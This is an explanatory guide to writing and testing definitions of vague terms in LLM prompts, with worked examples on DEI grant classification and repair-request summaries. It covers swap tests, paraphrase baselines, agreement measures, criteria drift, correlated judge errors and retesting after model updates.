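Ruth's test showed that the model calls a project DEI because of its subject, while she cares about its aim. Putting her definition in the prompt usually improves the answers, but the model may keep its old reading of "DEI" where it conflicts with hers. Ruth therefore has to choose a fix and then check that it worked.

### Choosing a repair

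The simplest fix is to replace the word with something measurable, as the housing association did when it changed "recent" to "in the past 12 months". This works when the author can count what they want. One number may not suit every request, so OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 gives a separate limit of two sentences for simple yes-or-no questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* instead keeps the word "concise" and explains it. Its sample prompt asks the model to "Stay concise without becoming curt" and to give enough context for the user to understand and trust the answer. That tells the model what to keep when shortening an answer, but "curt" is also vague, so the author would still have to compare outputs.

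A term used for sorting, such as "DEI", usually needs a definition that lists what it includes and, especially, what it excludes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find harmful posts on the social network Bluesky. When the models received only a short description of each kind of harm, they flagged far more posts than people did. Detailed rules about what each label covers, with exceptions, roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised the F1 score by up to 25%. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the harmful posts and flags few harmless ones.

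With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 on 1,000 random posts. People had judged only 27 of those posts harmful, so the exact scores are uncertain. The fall in flagging is better evidence that exclusions could help with an overly broad reading like the one Ruth found.

Labelled examples help when a boundary is easier to show than to describe. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with past decisions as examples as it did with the written policy (0.59 and 0.60), but the examples roughly tripled the time and cost of each run. For most prompts, a definition with a few examples of difficult cases is a sensible compromise.

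An "unclear" option is useful when some cases lack a fact that the definition requires. If a protest must have at least 50 participants, nobody can classify a news report that doesn't give the size of the crowd. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, gave models this option and tried five definitions of "protest" on the same texts. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, labeled 18.6% of the texts unclear under one definition and 63.2% under another. Somebody then has to read the unclear cases, which takes time.

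The author can also drop the word. "Enthusiastic" could be deleted if the comparison of outputs shows that it mainly adds exaggeration. Instead of asking about DEI, Ruth could ask, "Does this project aim to broaden the range of people who study, teach or take part in the humanities?"

### A full replacement for "concise"

The housing association's first prompt asked for "a concise summary for the repair team". The author could replace that phrase with:

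> Write a summary for the repairer who will visit the flat. Use at most 60 words. Include these details if the request or the repair record gives them:
>
> - what is broken, and in which room
> - anything that could make the fault dangerous
> - what the tenant has already tried
> - when someone will be at home
> - repairs to the same item in the past 12 months
>
> Leave out greetings, complaints about earlier service and anything else the repairer does not need. If the details do not fit in 60 words, go over the limit and keep them all. If the request does not give a time when someone will be at home, write "Access times not given".

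A good summary might read, "Kitchen tap drips constantly. Tenant has replaced the washer. Home on weekdays after 4 pm. Same tap repaired in March."

The instruction about going over the limit matters because the listed details may not fit within it. Without that instruction, the model would either drop a detail or exceed the limit, and the author wouldn't know which. The last sentence lets a repairer tell whether a fact was missing to begin with or the model left it out.

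### Two definitions of "DEI"

Ruth's new prompt uses a layout similar to what Halterman and Keith (2024) recommend in *Codebook LLMs*. In their layout, each category has a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what belongs and what doesn't, and examples of both. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model that applies content policies, also recommends headers and clear categories rather than an essay.

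> Decide whether the project below is a DEI project.
>
> Definition: A DEI project has a stated aim of broadening the range of people who study, teach or take part in the humanities.
>
> Include: Fellowships, training and access schemes for people who rarely enter the field, whether because of race, sex, income, disability or where they live.
>
> Exclude: Projects that are about such a group but do not have this aim. Words like "community" or "inclusive" are not enough.
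>
> First give a one-sentence reason that quotes the part of the description you relied on. Then answer "Yes", "No" or "Unclear". Use "Unclear" only if the description does not give the project's aim.

A different foundation might want to know how much research it has funded about minorities and women. It could keep the rest of the prompt and change the definition:

> Definition: A DEI project is mainly about the history, culture or experience of women or of a racial, ethnic or religious minority.
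>
> Include: Histories, editions, films and exhibitions about such a group, whatever their aim.
>
> Exclude: Projects that mention such a group only in passing, and training schemes on other subjects, even if they recruit from such a group.

It would also change the last line, so that "Unclear" applies when the description doesn't give the main subject. The two definitions lead to different answers:

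| Project | Defined by aim | Defined by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships to bring more first-generation students into archaeology | Yes | No |
| A documentary about a strike by Mexican American miners | No | Yes |
| Training students from tribal colleges to edit Cherokee newspapers | Yes | Yes |
| An edition of a medieval treatise on tides | No | No |

Ruth has to choose a definition based on what the foundation wants to know, because no test of the model can show which definition is right. Anyone who reads the results needs to see the definition as well as the label "DEI".

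### Why better answers don't prove that the model uses the definition

Suppose Ruth's new prompt cuts the false positives from 16 to six. The model may now be looking for the project's aim, or the longer instructions may have made it more reluctant to answer "Yes" to anything. Ruth can't tell from most descriptions, such as the one about tides, which reading the model used, because her definition and the model's old reading give the same answer.

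Halterman and Keith found that a model can miss an exclusion in a definition. They tested small open models on three codebooks that political scientists had written, covering protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and the promises in party manifestos. Mistral 7B labelled a manifesto sentence supporting more money for education as support for welfare, although the definition of that category included the sentence "This category excludes education."

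They also tested whether models would follow an arbitrary exclusion. They added a rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. They ran two models on all four combinations of original or changed codebook and original or changed document. The models should have rejected the category only when both the codebook and the document were changed, but both did poorly. Ruth could run this test on ten clear positives in a few minutes, and if the model failed, she would know not to rely on her real exclusions.

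### The swap test

Halterman and Keith also proposed a more direct test, which reassigns the definitions among the labels. In a copy of the housing association's prompt, for example, the author could write:

> Urgent: a fault that can safely wait two weeks.
>
> Routine: a fault that is dangerous or leaves the home without heating or water.

A model that follows these definitions should label a gas leak "routine". If it answers "urgent", it is probably using the word's ordinary meaning. This version of the prompt is unsafe to use for real requests.

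In Halterman and Keith's study, the models did worse after the swap and also when neutral names such as "LABEL_1" replaced the original labels, so they had been getting some of their answers from the wording of those labels.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using the same three sources of text. They reassigned every definition to a different label, in ten different ways, and gave 1,000 texts from each source to Mistral 7B. They counted how often the model's answer matched the new definition and how often it matched the label's original meaning.

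| Texts | Number of labels | Matched the new definition | Matched the original meaning | Another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

A model that picked labels at random would have matched the new definition about 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so Mistral 7B did little better than chance. The swap still affected its answers. With the original definitions, its F1 score on the texts about Pakistan was about 0.55, and after the swap it gave the original label only 21% of the time. F1 differs somewhat from the percentage of correct answers, but not enough to explain so large a fall. The new definitions seem to have confused the model more often than they led it to the matching label.

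Mistral 7B is small and old. Mishra and colleagues also ran a shorter test on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, with 200 texts per source and one rearrangement. Llama matched the new definition 24.5% of the time for both the protests and the violence in Pakistan, but never for the manifestos. It still matched the original meaning at least about twice as often. The study doesn't include current frontier models, which could do much better.

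The test is also extreme, because nobody who writes a real prompt defines "urgent" as something that can wait. A person given that definition might reasonably suspect a mistake. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 definitions that contradicted their labels in a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, and GPT-4 declined to answer. Anyone who runs a swap test should count such refusals separately, because a model can detect the contradiction only by processing the definition.

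Mohammadi and colleagues also tried definitions that were only slightly wrong. Under one, a sentence follows from another if it is possibly true, whereas the correct definition requires it to be necessarily true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 out of 1 with both the slightly wrong definitions and the correct ones, so it may have used the usual meaning both times. This is more worrying for Ruth than the full-swap results, because she is also making a small change to the meaning of a familiar word.

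Accuracy can rise without any improvement on the swap test. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small models sort what one political actor does to another into 15 categories. Average F1 rose from 0.457 with only the category names to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. After a swap, the models scored 0.105 with the short definitions and 0.081 with the fuller ones. But the original names still appeared elsewhere in the swapped prompts, so contradictory instructions may explain part of this failure.

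He, Brandt and colleagues also reversed the order of the definitions, which should have made no difference. The reversal changed 21.2% of the model's answers with the fullest codebook, although overall accuracy stayed almost the same. This test is also useful for other prompts that define several categories, because an accuracy score may not show the changes.

### Examples and leftover uses of the word

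Examples that match a new definition can make a model much more likely to follow it. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral 7B labelled texts similar to the one it had to classify. When they reassigned every definition but left the old labels on the examples, the model's average F1 for the new meanings was between 0.021 and 0.025. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, the average F1 rose to between 0.485 and 0.704.

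The model may have been copying the examples more than applying the definitions. To check, Mishra and colleagues used a simple program that gave each text the most common label among its examples. With the original labels, this program achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral 7B had gained from examples on the manifestos and the texts about Pakistan. Examples chosen at random lowered the scores. Ruth should therefore choose examples close to her difficult cases, and also test the prompt on cases that don't closely resemble the examples.

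Old examples can undo a new definition, and so can an ordinary sentence elsewhere in the prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairs of words. When told that "letter" meant "mouse" and asked to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray", the model was more likely to answer "letter" than "mouse". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59%. But adding one normal sentence about a mouse after the instruction made "mouse" the more likely answer again.

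A prompt's author should search the whole prompt for other uses of the word. If Ruth's prompt begins "You are helping with our review of diversity grants", she should change that line, because it suggests the reading her definition excludes.

### Comparing two plausible definitions

A less extreme test compares two definitions that somebody might really choose. The prompt's author runs the same texts through the prompt under each definition and counts how many answers change. Some will change just because the wording is different, so the author also rewords one definition without changing its rules. The share of answers that change after this rewording is the paraphrase baseline.

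For definitions d and d′, the calculation is:

change(d, d′) = texts that get different answers ÷ all texts

If Ruth runs 200 descriptions and 62 answers change when she replaces the aim definition with the subject definition, the rate of change is 31%. If a paraphrase changes ten answers, the baseline is 5%. The gap of 26 percentage points is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the definition's rules and not just its wording. She doesn't need to label any of the descriptions.

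Mamaev and colleagues did this for six concepts with 25 published definitions. They used 4,908 news texts for protest and assassination, reusing the assassination texts for terrorism, and 600 texts for each of the other three concepts. They averaged the changes over every pair of competing definitions. Each table cell gives the share of answers that changed with the definition, followed by the paraphrase baseline.

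| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% / 5.6% | 44.1% / 8.7% | 47.1% / 12.0% |
| Assassination | 53.7% / 11.7% | 40.3% / 15.2% | 48.6% / 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 41.1% / 13.8% | 22.1% / 10.9% | 38.8% / 13.9% |
| Hate speech | 3.4% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 2.2% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9% / 7.6% | 30.4% / 11.8% | 21.0% / 11.8% |
| Fake news | 17.2% / 9.7% | 14.3% / 4.9% | 61.0% / 22.2% |

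Changing the definition always had a larger effect than rewording it, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. The models could also apply specific clauses. For example, one text described dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models counted this as a protest under the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition but not under its 2024 definition, and each gave the new exclusion of striking workers' pickets as the reason.

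The direction of the changes is also evidence. The 2024 definition is stricter, so it should remove cases and add none. Gemma changed 264 answers from "include" to "exclude" and only ten the other way. If Ruth adds an exclusion to her definition, almost no answers should change from "No" to "Yes", and she can count those that do.

The figures for protest, assassination and terrorism are high partly because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included disputed cases of protest and assassination. The figure of 61.0% for Sonnet on fake news is unreliable because Sonnet received the texts in batches of up to 50 and often gave a whole batch the same answer. When the researchers ran one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 answers changed. They recommend investigating any prompt with a high paraphrase baseline.

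Some of the baseline may also be ordinary variation between runs. When Sonnet labelled 182 protest and assassination texts again with unchanged prompts, 8.2% of its answers changed. Ruth should therefore run her prompt twice, as Leila did with one of hers.

This test shows that a definition affects the answers, but not that the answers are right. The answers could change a lot between Ruth's two definitions even if the model misapplies both, so she still needs her labelled cases.

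### Models and people under different definitions

People also change their answers when the definition changes, but apparently less than models do. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans and four models rate bias in 300 news articles on a scale from 1 to 6. For each of four types of bias, the study used definitions based on three different concepts. For example, one definition of linguistic bias was about loaded words and another was about demeaning labels. Each person saw only one definition of each type.

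Changing the definition shifted the models' ratings more than people's, except for Llama 3.1 8B on gender bias, where it gave nearly every article the lowest rating. For linguistic bias, the largest difference between the average ratings under two definitions was 0.84 points for people and 1.08 to 1.47 points for the models. For context bias, it was 0.21 for people and 0.71 to 0.78 for the models. The models' confidence hardly varied, so a user could not tell from it that a different definition would have changed the rating.

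Wessel and colleagues suggest that people apply a broad idea of bias, while models follow the wording more literally. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only the ratings, not how people or models reached them.

The researchers also wrote a short and a long version of each definition. For people, the longer version made a clear difference only for linguistic bias, and that difference was much smaller than the one made by the choice of concept. This is consistent with the Bluesky results, because the longer definitions explained the same concept in more detail but left out edge cases and negative examples, whereas the Bluesky rules included exceptions. If Ruth has 50 words to add, she should use them for exclusions and difficult cases.

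For three of the four types, ratings changed more between definitions for articles with middling ratings than for clear-cut ones. So Ruth should include plenty of borderline cases when she compares definitions. If she used only obvious cases, the model could appear to ignore both definitions even if it was using them.

### When a model follows a wrong definition

A model that responds to definitions in a prompt will also respond to bad ones. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful language. For each collection, it compared the correct definition with definitions from other collections.

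Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, lowered the share of comments the models flagged by about 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones raised it by 9 to 13 points. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout. One wrong definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones (82.6% and 82.0%), perhaps because it was closer to how people had labelled the comments.

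The correct definitions raised average accuracy by only about two points over a prompt that just named the task. Across all the prompts with definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of the errors they had made without them, but only 20.8% of the errors they had made with more than 90% confidence. If the model confidently labels the miners' documentary as DEI, Ruth's definition may well not change that answer.

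Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate on that collection (a correlation of 0.41, after allowing for differences between collections). Ruth has already collected definitions by asking, so if two models are otherwise equally good, she could start with the one whose definition is closer to hers.

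### How both findings can be true

Mistral 7B mostly failed to follow reassigned definitions, while the models in the toxicity study changed their answers to fit wrong ones, probably because the wrong definitions stayed closer to the word's ordinary meaning. A definition of toxicity that requires an attack on a group is still about toxicity, so the model can follow it by flagging fewer comments. To follow a reassigned definition, the model has to use a word for something it never normally means.

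Definitions also seem to affect some cases much more than others. In the toxicity study, adding a definition changed between 9% and 23% of the answers, whichever definition the model received. A model's earlier associations may decide the cases where it is already confident, while the definition has more effect on the rest. This would fit the larger changes for middling news articles and the difficulty of correcting confident errors.

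The models' size and age probably matter too. Mamaev and colleagues used much newer models than Mishra and colleagues. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the toxicity study also included a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. None of these studies both ran a full swap and compared plausible definitions on the same texts, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

The two failures need different fixes. If the model ignores an exclusion, the prompt's author can add examples or change the label, but if it correctly applies a bad definition, only a better definition will help. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a later paper by Halterman and Keith, argues that a more accurate model can't remove the bias that an incomplete definition causes. If Ruth forgets to mention online courses, for example, a more accurate model will apply her incomplete definition more consistently.

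### A sequence to run

Ruth can now check her new prompt in four steps. The figures are invented.

1. **Define the term.** She writes the definition with its exclusions, asks Dan to apply it to ten difficult cases, and removes other uses of "DEI" or "diversity" from the prompt. She runs the new prompt on her original 60 descriptions, where false positives fall from 16 to six. A fair test will need new cases.

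2. **Compare definitions and paraphrases.** She takes 200 unlabelled descriptions and runs her prompt twice, then runs two paraphrases and the subject definition. Dan confirms that the paraphrases keep the same rules. Repeating the prompt changes 2% of the answers, the paraphrases change 5% on average, and the subject definition changes 31%. If the subject definition had changed only 7%, she would have little evidence that the model was using either definition. She could then try the elephant test or a full swap to find out whether it responds to definitions at all.

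3. **Retest on unused cases.** She and Dan label 100 new descriptions before seeing the model's answers. Fifty are about a minority group or women but have no aim of widening participation, because that is where the model went wrong before. The model still answers "Yes" to nine of these 50. Ruth reads its reasons and finds that most of them mention the project's subject, which her definition excludes.

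4. **Try a neutral label.** She replaces "DEI project" with "Category A project" throughout the prompt and keeps the definition the same. On the same 50 descriptions, the model now answers "Yes" to two. The word "DEI" was probably causing most of the remaining errors, so she keeps the neutral label and confirms the result on another set of new descriptions.

A neutral label doesn't always help. In the study by He, Brandt and colleagues, the models' accuracy with short definitions was 0.612 under the original names, and their F1 score was 0.566 under neutral ones. The original names apparently gave the models some useful information. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that three small language models lost between 0.30 and 0.55 in accuracy when a label contradicted its definition, but that one system in the study gave the same answer to 98.6% of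 items when the labels were arbitrary. Ruth should check that the model still answers "Yes" to her clear positives under "Category A". If it doesn't, she can try a plain description such as "participation project", which avoids the associations of "DEI" but still describes what to look for.

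## What can still go wrong after the checks are passed

Ruth's prompt now gives the answers she wants on nearly all of her test cases. Her count of DEI projects could still mislead its readers. The most basic reason is that other people may read her definition differently, which has little to do with the model.

### People who disagree about the term

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook that sorts national leaders' statements after European Council summits by whether the leader claims credit for an outcome, shares the credit, shifts the blame or merely describes what happened. According to earlier studies they cite, the original coders, who had several rounds of training, reached an agreement of 0.78, while independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached only about 0.43.

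The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose Ruth and Dan separately label 50 difficult descriptions. Both answer "Yes" to 14 and "No" to 24, and they differ on 12, so the observed disagreement is 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24. Of their 100 labels, 40 are "Yes" and 60 are "No". Two labels drawn at random from the 100 would differ with probability 2 × 40 × 60 ÷ (100 × 99) ≈ 0.485. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.485 ≈ 0.51.

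Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works for any number of coders. An alpha of 0.78 means the trained coders disagreed 22% as often as they would have by chance, and 0.43 means the independent coders disagreed 57% as often as they would have by chance.

Tai and Li suggest that the first group learned conventions in training that were never written down. For example, one rule in the codebook treated a statement that Europe "must" do something as descriptive, but another allowed leaders to claim credit for future actions. Some statements fit both rules, and a newcomer can't know which rule the original team preferred.

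A model that has only the codebook is in the same position as the independent coders. We shouldn't expect it to reach 0.78 unless someone writes down the missing rules or supplies labelled examples. It might score above 0.43 by guessing the conventions correctly. But if it matches the original labels far better than careful people can from the same text, it may have seen those labels in training.

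Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared their own labels with those of 13 models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The researchers and models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. The researchers' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric.

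On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an average alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with the researchers. On the other seven tasks, the researchers averaged 0.28 and the same models averaged 0.29 to 0.44. The models also had the most trouble with the texts that people disagreed about.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human labels on quality alone. That doesn't apply to Ruth, because her own reading is the standard. The researchers also deliberately avoided training or discussing difficult cases, so an experienced team would probably have agreed more. The more useful result for Ruth is that human agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64 when the researchers rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and exclusions. Most of the recent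 models improved too.

A low alpha between two people who have the same definition is therefore the warning sign. But alpha, like kappa, can be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare. On one task, pairs of researchers agreed on 90% of texts but their alpha was 0.37. Even when people agree, their reasons may differ, as they sometimes did when evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gave the same score, so Ruth and Dan should compare their reasons as well as their labels.

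The next step depends on the cause of the error. Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten examples of each common error. The model may have ignored a clear rule, the definition may be unclear, or the human label may be wrong. Sometimes the definition doesn't address the question, and someone has to make a new decision. In a set of reports on violence in Pakistan, Tai and Li found that almost identical accounts of security forces destroying militants' hideouts had opposite labels, and a better definition can't make a model match both.

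Some cases will stay doubtful, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Suppose 300 of the foundation's 2,000 grants are clearly DEI projects and another 120 could reasonably be classified either way. The foundation can report that between 15% and 21% of its grants were DEI projects, instead of giving a single figure that depends on how the model classified the doubtful ones.

### A standard that shifts while the user reads

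Even one person may not apply the same standard for long. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people grade a model's outputs, mostly names it had extracted from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

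The researchers named this criteria drift. They also described a catch-22 in which people needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

Drift can be a form of learning, but going from "all" to "most" may also mean accepting whatever the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that some of its participants' themes became less common after they reviewed outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether the change reflects a real discovery or a reaction to the outputs the person happened to see.

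Later tools are designed to accommodate the drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes one that builds scoring rules by looking for what outputs with the same score have in common. *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for programming teachers, addresses the overlaps and conflicts that can arise when people add criteria along the way. Ruth could have this problem if she keeps adding exclusions to her definition.

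The largest study of shifting standards is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can prefer one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

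The rise also appeared among repeat votes from the same internet address, so new and stricter visitors can't fully explain it. People may have asked harder questions over time, but the rise remained when the researchers accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. People became harder to satisfy, but they didn't change their minds about which answer was better. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

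Leila should therefore compare two versions of her prompt side by side, instead of asking in March and again in September whether the answers are good enough. If she needs ratings over time, she can mix some old answers in with the new ones. For example, in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two rounds, with the same control idea in both. The researchers then subtracted the change in each person's rating of the control idea from that person's second-round ratings.

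Ruth can check herself for drift by relabelling 20 old descriptions every month or two without looking at her first labels. If more than one or two labels change, she should find out why. If her new reading is better, she should revise and date the definition, then relabel every case the change affects. She should not keep the old reading just to look consistent, because that hides the drift from anyone who reads the results. One of the nine participants did this twice, giving a bad grade only to match earlier grades.

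### Models that share a misreading

If a second model replaces human checking, errors shared by the two models can make the check look more reassuring even though it catches fewer mistakes. Suppose Ruth's model mislabels 20 of 100 descriptions, and an equally accurate second model labels the same 100. If their errors were unrelated, the second model would be right on about 16 of those 20, and the two would agree on about 68 descriptions. If they shared 17 errors, the second model would catch only three, but the two would agree on 94 descriptions.

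Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using a more accurate model as a judge doesn't make its errors more independent. Models usually overrated less accurate models when grading them, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

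*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same problem in work more like Leila's. The researchers had models judge essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. One model, Jev, gives only a probability for each permitted answer. On the errors Jev was most confident about, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors.

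In that study, an answer was "wrong" if it differed from people's labels. The models mostly gave lower scores than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people's unwritten conventions could explain this. So the models may have shared a reasonable reading of incomplete instructions, as the independent coders of the summit statements may have done. Either way, the judge would approve answers that Leila would reject.

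The sign to look for is two models agreeing with each other more than either agrees with people. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, likewise recommends comparing judges with human labels or the facts of the task. Disagreement between models is still useful, because Nakamura and colleagues found much more of it on texts that divided people. But people also need to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree. Even if Leila finds no errors in 50 such cases, the true error rate could be as high as 6%, by the 3 ÷ n rule.

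### Inputs unlike the test cases

Ruth tested her prompt on short descriptions of past grants, but next year's applicants may propose a kind of project that her definition doesn't mention. Nakamura and colleagues note that a growing collection of texts keeps producing new borderline cases. If the foundation publishes the definition, some applicants may add a sentence about broadening participation to get the label.

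One sign is a change in the share of "Yes" or "Unclear" answers. If 12% of Ruth's random sample were "Yes" and a new batch has 25%, she should read 30 of the new descriptions before she trusts the result. The shift doesn't prove there is an error, because the projects may really have changed.

In a long conversation, the definition usually comes at the start, and later messages may weaken it by using the same word in its ordinary sense. In the word-substitution tests by Goworek and Dubossarsky, one ordinary sentence was enough to weaken a new meaning. A tenant who keeps calling a dripping tap "urgent" might have a similar effect on the housing association's model, although a larger model may be less affected.

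The author can test this by placing a labelled request at the end of a real conversation of 20 or 30 messages, then comparing the model's answer with its answer to the same request sent alone. If the answers differ, the program can make each decision in a separate request that contains only the definition and the relevant facts.

An agent is harder to test because it acts on its reading of a term, and its later steps build on the earlier ones. Suppose the housing association tells an agent to delete "old" repair appointments. The agent may label ten sample appointments correctly but still delete the wrong records if half the records in the calendar have no date. A realistic test runs the agent on a copy of the calendar and compares the records before and after. In real use, a change that nobody asked for is a sign of a misreading, so the agent should keep a log and ask for approval before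 deleting anything.

### A new version of the model

Yang and colleagues found that a model update can break a working prompt, and the update may be easy to miss. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than it had in March, although the service kept its name. A prompt's author should use a dated model version where the company offers one.

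Wording that improves one model's results can worsen another's. Tai and Li wrote a clarification about shared credit to correct errors by Gemma 4 31B. The clarification raised Gemma's F1 score for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.029.

An unchanged accuracy score doesn't guarantee unchanged results, either. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed a school trial by having different models score the pupils' writing. The estimated benefit of the lessons varied with the model, and a model's correlation with the reference scores didn't reliably predict the error in that estimate. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the choice of model reversed the direction of one estimated effect but barely changed another. If Ruth compares the share of DEI projects between regions, a new model version could change the difference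 she finds even if its overall accuracy is the same.

A small retest would catch many of these changes:

1. Ruth keeps 100 labelled cases that she never uses as examples in the prompt. At least half are close to the boundary, and a few are cases where an error would be serious. She saves the prompt, the settings, the model version and the answers.
2. She tests the current version twice, each time taking the most common of five answers to each case. If three answers differ between the two tests, that is the normal variation.
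3. She tests the new version in the same way and counts the answers that have become wrong and those that have become right.
4. She keeps the old version if the newly wrong answers outnumber the newly right ones by six or more, if a serious case is newly wrong, or if more than ten answers have changed in either direction.

If a changed answer were equally likely to become wrong or right, six newly wrong answers and no newly right ones would happen by chance in about one test in 64. The same margin of six is weaker evidence when more answers change. A result at least as uneven as 12 newly wrong and six newly right would happen by chance in about one test in eight, which is one reason for the separate limit of ten changes.

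Tai and Li's rule of thumb is that a test set needs about 8 ÷ p cases to detect a change that affects a share p of them. A set of 100 can reveal a change that affects 8% of cases, but detecting one that affects 2% would take about 400. They worked this out for improvements to a codebook, and the same arithmetic applies when a model gets worse.

If the new version fails, Ruth can read the changed cases, revise the prompt and repeat the earlier checks. If the company is about to withdraw the old version, people should review the labels until the new version passes.

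Leila also has to watch for updates to her judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates such updates by switching to a smaller judge model or giving the judge a stricter prompt. Leila can check whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the answers by having the new judge regrade old answers she has stored. Those answers haven't changed, so a clear shift in their scores must come from the judge.

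### Terms that a prompt should perhaps not settle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues question an assumption behind all of these remedies, that somebody should settle the term's meaning in the prompt. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model produces a single one, bypassing the ways people usually negotiate, dispute and justify meanings. A word like "bat" doesn't count when the context makes the right meaning clear.

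Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences between a model settling what a word means and a person or institution doing so. Models are cheap and always available, so one tendency can affect a huge number of decisions. People often accept a model's polished reply as the final answer, when they would treat a friend's answer as something to think about. Unlike a model, a court or a medical body follows a known procedure and has named authors, so others can appeal against its interpretation or publish a rival one.

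They list nine risks:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| People stop weighing the meanings themselves | A museum chatbot tells visitors what an artwork means |
| Learners get less practice at interpreting | A tutoring chatbot gives one settled meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby* |
| Power over meaning moves to the companies that build models | Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering political questions |
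| Other readings and borderline cases disappear | An Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which library books depicted "sex acts"; a yes or no for the Bible hides that it is a borderline case |
| The model's values replace the user's and look neutral | A manager asks who is most "qualified" and gets a name without the standard behind it |
| An early reading becomes the default | A model's "toxic" labels become the accepted answers in a research dataset |
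| All models settle a term in the same way | Models name the same few "prominent figures" in many languages |
| Groups lose a shared meaning | Two users learn different meanings of "equality" and talk past each other |
| People become less willing to leave a question open | Heavy users of an AI assistant grow uncomfortable with open-ended problems |

The humanities grant review fits several rows, since nobody could say which meaning of "DEI" ChatGPT had used. Other examples are weaker because the manager is hypothetical and the tutoring chatbot apparently answered as Gatsby, who might well have only one view of the light. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a framework and hope that others will measure how often these harms occur.

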